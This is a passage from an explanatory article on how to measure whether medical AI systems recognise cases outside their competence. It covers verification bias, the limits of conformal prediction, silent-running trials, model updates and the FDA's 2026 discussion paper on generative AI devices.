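The rule of three also ignores everything known before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* for using that information, because a deliberately cautious upper limit can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a system has recognised all 30 cases of a rare infection. The rule puts the upper limit on its miss rate at 10%, which seems too high if the system misses only one in 500 cases of similar infections. But this assumes that a system that recognises the similar infections will also recognise the rare one, which is often the point in dispute.

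### Misses that nobody looks for

These calculations assume that someone knows which cases were out of scope. In an ordinary clinic, specialists examine only the patients the generalist refers, and the others go home.

The reluctant generalist, for example, hands over 68 of its 1,000 patients and catches 50 of the 100 out-of-scope cases. Specialists confirm those 50. If only five of the 50 missed cases come to light, because a patient returns or a family complains, the clinic knows of 55 out-of-scope cases. The generalist caught 50 of them, so the clinic calculates a sensitivity of 91%, when the true figure is 50%.

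This is *verification bias*, and it is common in medical research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies of diagnostic tests in major journals.

The clinic can correct the bias by following up a random sample of the patients the generalist kept. If it follows up 93 of the 932 and finds five misses, it can estimate that there were about 50 in all, which gives the right sensitivity. But such a sample could easily contain anywhere from two to nine misses by chance, so the estimated sensitivity could range from 71% down to 36%.

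Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how fragile such corrections are when researchers find few misses. They cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Only 122 of its 435 participants had the definitive examination, which found no disease in anyone who had tested negative. Finding the disease in one of those people would have lowered the figure to 70%. In their simulations of a screening programme, a study of 5,000 people that verified 10% of them was about as precise as a study of 100 people that verified everyone.

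Clinics can't always give the definitive test to people who seem well. In an American study of scans for blood clots in the lung, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had the definitive test, a more invasive X-ray examination. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that for the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. A clinic could do the same for the patients its generalist sends home, if it can trace those who move away or go to another hospital.

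### A guarantee that holds on average

Some developers also offer a mathematical guarantee based on conformal prediction. Machcha and colleagues used this method to make lists of answers with at least a 90% chance of containing the right one.

Suppose the developer has 999 past cases with known diagnoses that the program was not trained on. The developer ranks them by the probability that the program gave to the right diagnosis, from highest to lowest. If that probability is 15% for the 900th case, the program lists, for every new patient, each diagnosis to which it gives at least 15%. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 999, their case is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that it falls in the first 900 and the right diagnosis is on the list.

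This works for any program, because a poor one produces longer lists. But the 90% is an average over all patients, and the failures can be distributed among them in any way. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have common conditions and 100 have rare ones.

| | Common conditions on the list | Rare conditions on the list | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures spread evenly | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 90% |
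| All failures on rare conditions | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% |

Both programs keep the promise. The second could be one that has never learned the rare conditions.

Real programs tend to resemble the second row. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, applied the method to photographs of seven skin conditions. The guarantee held overall, but the lists contained the right answer more often than the guaranteed rate for ordinary moles and less often for every other condition, including melanoma.

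Mehrtens and colleagues warn against a clinic keeping patients whose list has one diagnosis and handing over the rest, because the guarantee does not apply to the single-diagnosis lists taken separately. Suppose a program lists both "benign" and "malignant" for 90% of moles and only the wrong label for the other 10%. The right label is on the list 90% of the time, but the program misdiagnoses every mole the clinic keeps. In practice, single answers are usually more accurate than the rest, but that depends on how good the program's confidence estimates are, and conformal prediction does not guarantee it.

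### Why no method can promise this to each patient

A patient would prefer a 90% guarantee for people with exactly their findings. In 2012 two papers, Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* and Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that no useful method can give that guarantee without making assumptions about the population.

Vovk's result for diagnoses applies to patients whose exact combination of findings never recurs, which includes nearly everyone if the records are detailed enough. No past case shows what such a patient has, so a method that must work in every possible population has to allow for any diagnosis. Vovk proves that each possible diagnosis must have at least a 90% chance of appearing on the patient's list. With 1,000 possible diagnoses, the average list would contain at least 900.

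A clinic could avoid this by recording less. If it noted only a child's age in years and whether she had a fever and had vomited, many children would have identical records, and the program could learn from the earlier ones. But the girl with meningococcal disease would have the same record as thousands of children with viruses, and a 90% guarantee for all of them could hold even if the program missed every child like her.

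Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, such as being right for 95% of patients in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. They studied predictions of quantities, such as a fall in blood pressure, for which the method gives a range instead of a list. Their theorem implies that meeting this guarantee is essentially as hard as being right for 99.5% of all patients, because all the failures might fall in one group, and 5% of a tenth is 0.5%. The ranges would usually be too wide to be much use.

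A developer can keep the promise if they choose the groups in advance and have enough cases from each. Vovk describes a version that sets a separate threshold for every diagnosis. It needs at least nine past cases of a disease at 90%, and 99 at 99%. With fewer, it has to put the disease on every patient's list.

In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) propose a way to set a threshold for a class with no such cases, based on how the trained program separates that class from others. On photographs of everyday objects, the method raised the success rate for the worst-served class by about six percentage points. They also found that with fewer than about 35 test cases per class, nobody could have demonstrated an improvement, even for a method given the answers. For many rare diseases, a developer might therefore have a method that works but be unable to show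 it.

### What tests can show

A cheaper way to get 300 out-of-scope cases is to collect them from hospital records and mix them with ordinary ones. This can quickly reveal a bad system. But hospital records contain only cases that someone eventually diagnosed, often with findings that a GP would not have had at the first visit. The result also depends on which diseases the developer picks. Even if the 300 cases came from 300 diseases chosen at random from the 6,172 in Orphanet, a system could score perfectly and still always miss about 60 diseases. And if a clinician makes the final decision, the test may overstate how well the clinician and system perform together, since radiologists missed far fewer cancers when half of the mammograms contained one.

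Another test is to withhold some conditions from training, as the Google researchers did with skin diseases. This comes closest to testing whether a program can notice something new. Their final test had 937 cases of unseen conditions, but these covered only 65 diseases. Cases of the same disease tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample size for predicting performance on another unfamiliar disease is closer to 65 than to 937. Even a program that recognised all 65 as unfamiliar could still miss nearly 5% of new conditions, or more if they differed from those withheld. Developers can hardly run this test on a large language model, because its training text mentions almost every known disease.

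Developers can also run a system silently beside clinicians, who don't see its answers. British researchers did this with a program that reads chest X-rays, in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. Silent running puts no patient at risk. It also uses the real mix of patients, as *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* points out, and it reduces verification bias, because clinicians will refer some patients the system would have kept.

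A silent test doesn't reveal patients missed by both the system and the clinician, though. It also can't directly show how the system would change clinicians' decisions, according to *High Time for Pathology AI*. Nor does it show whether a chatbot could get the information it needs from patients, because in the test it reads what a clinician asked and wrote down.

A developer can also start with a narrow range of cases under full review and widen it in stages. The early stages are usually too small to reveal rare dangers. If a first phase of 250 patients, the size used in Utah's prescription pilot, passes without a serious mistake, that rules out only mistakes that affect more than about one patient in 80. Another 1,000 patients without one would lower the limit to about one in 400. Each widening also brings in cases about which the earlier results provide little evidence. For example, a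 good record with blood pressure tablets does not show that a system can recognise trouble in patients on insulin.

### When the model or the patients change

Each of these results applies to a particular version of a system and a particular population. If the program in the second row of the table is used at a clinic where 20% of patients have rare conditions, its lists will contain the right diagnosis for 80% of patients instead of 90%, even though the program hasn't changed.

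Mehrtens and colleagues found this kind of failure in programs that look for tumours in microscope images. The guarantee held at the clinics that supplied the training images, but not at two others. It also failed when the researchers changed the proportion of images with tumours. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored it, but staff there would first have to label those images, and the conditions they most need to know about would still be rare.

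An update can also change what a system recognises. Many medical products rely on another company's language model, which that company may update after the product goes on sale. The product's developer can test the new version on the old 300 cases, but if the developer has used those cases to improve the system, they no longer represent cases that are new to it.

Some of the old evidence still applies. Suppose a developer runs both versions on the records of 100,000 past patients, and the new version keeps 200 whom the old one handed over. The new version can have missed at most 200 more cases than the old one. Specialists could review those 200 records to learn how much worse it is, at least for that population. They would still need to know how many cases the old version missed.

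### What the FDA asks for

In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as language models. The web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence developers should submit. So the FDA has asked for opinions but has not yet said how a developer should prove that such a device recognises its limits.

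The paper's ideas do bear on the problem. In its press release, the FDA (2026) describes a competence assessment inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. A device would first undergo standard tests outside the clinic, which the FDA calls benchmarking, and the developer would then confirm that it works as intended in clinical use. According to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, the tests might examine whether a device recognises urgent situations, stays within its purpose and explains its uncertainty. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the paper considers how to weigh overly cautious advice against advice that is not cautious enough, which is the trade-off in Chow's rule.

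The paper does not specify the number of cases. Lenz (2026), an expert in device regulation, notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that clinical confirmation could include silent running or a study that follows new patients, and that the FDA has asked for advice on sample sizes. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz doubts that it will, because in her experience it has been reluctant to do so.

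A good argument for the exchange is that only a device in wide use will reach 3 million patients. But monitoring finds missed cases only if someone checks the patients the device did not hand over. The paper suggests having clinicians review a sample of them, which would help if the clinicians also learned what later happened to those patients. Past practice is not encouraging. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists published evidence from after launch for two products that read photographs of the eye, LumineticsCore and Retmarker, and none for a dozen others.

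The comment period closed on 19 October. The FDA received more than 500 comments, with competing views on what it should do, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

### Compared with whom?

Nobody asks GPs for this kind of proof. They pass exams and work under supervision for some years, and after that hardly anyone counts the cases they miss. A GP who saw ten acutely ill children a week would need more than a century to see 300 with a serious infection.

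Doctors would probably fail the test anyway, since by Newman-Toker and colleagues' estimate they initially miss about 11% of dangerous diseases.

There are still reasons to ask more of a machine. A GP who doesn't recognise a disease endangers the patients of one practice, but a widely used system with the same gap endangers all its users. Exams are also better evidence about people, because medical schools have long experience of how doctors who pass them go on to work. Language models do well on similar questions but hardly ever choose "I don't know". If the FDA borrows its tests from medical training, it will need to check separately for abilities that examiners take for granted in people.

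Recognition should not have to be perfect, because no doctor or machine can tell apart two patients who show the same signs. If a health system waits for a perfect machine, its patients are left with what they have now, which may be a tired GP or no doctor at all.

A comparison with existing care is also much easier to test. If clinicians miss 11% of a set of dangerous cases, and a system misses no more than five of 100 such cases, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is lower than theirs. The clinicians' figure has to come from similar patients, assessed with the same information, but Newman-Toker and colleagues' 11% comes largely from hospitals. A system could also do better than clinicians on average by missing fewer strokes, while missing more rare infections.

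Existing care also differs from one user to another. Suppose 1,000 people use a system that recognises 70% of out-of-scope cases. Without it, 400 of them would have seen a GP who recognises 80%, and the other 600 would have seen nobody. If one in ten people in each group is out of scope, the system recognises 42 cases among the 600, all of which would otherwise have been missed. Among the 400, it recognises 28 cases where the GP would have recognised 32. The system therefore recognises 38 more cases overall, but the 400 would have been better off seeing the GP. To detect this difference, researchers have to ask users what they would have done without the system.
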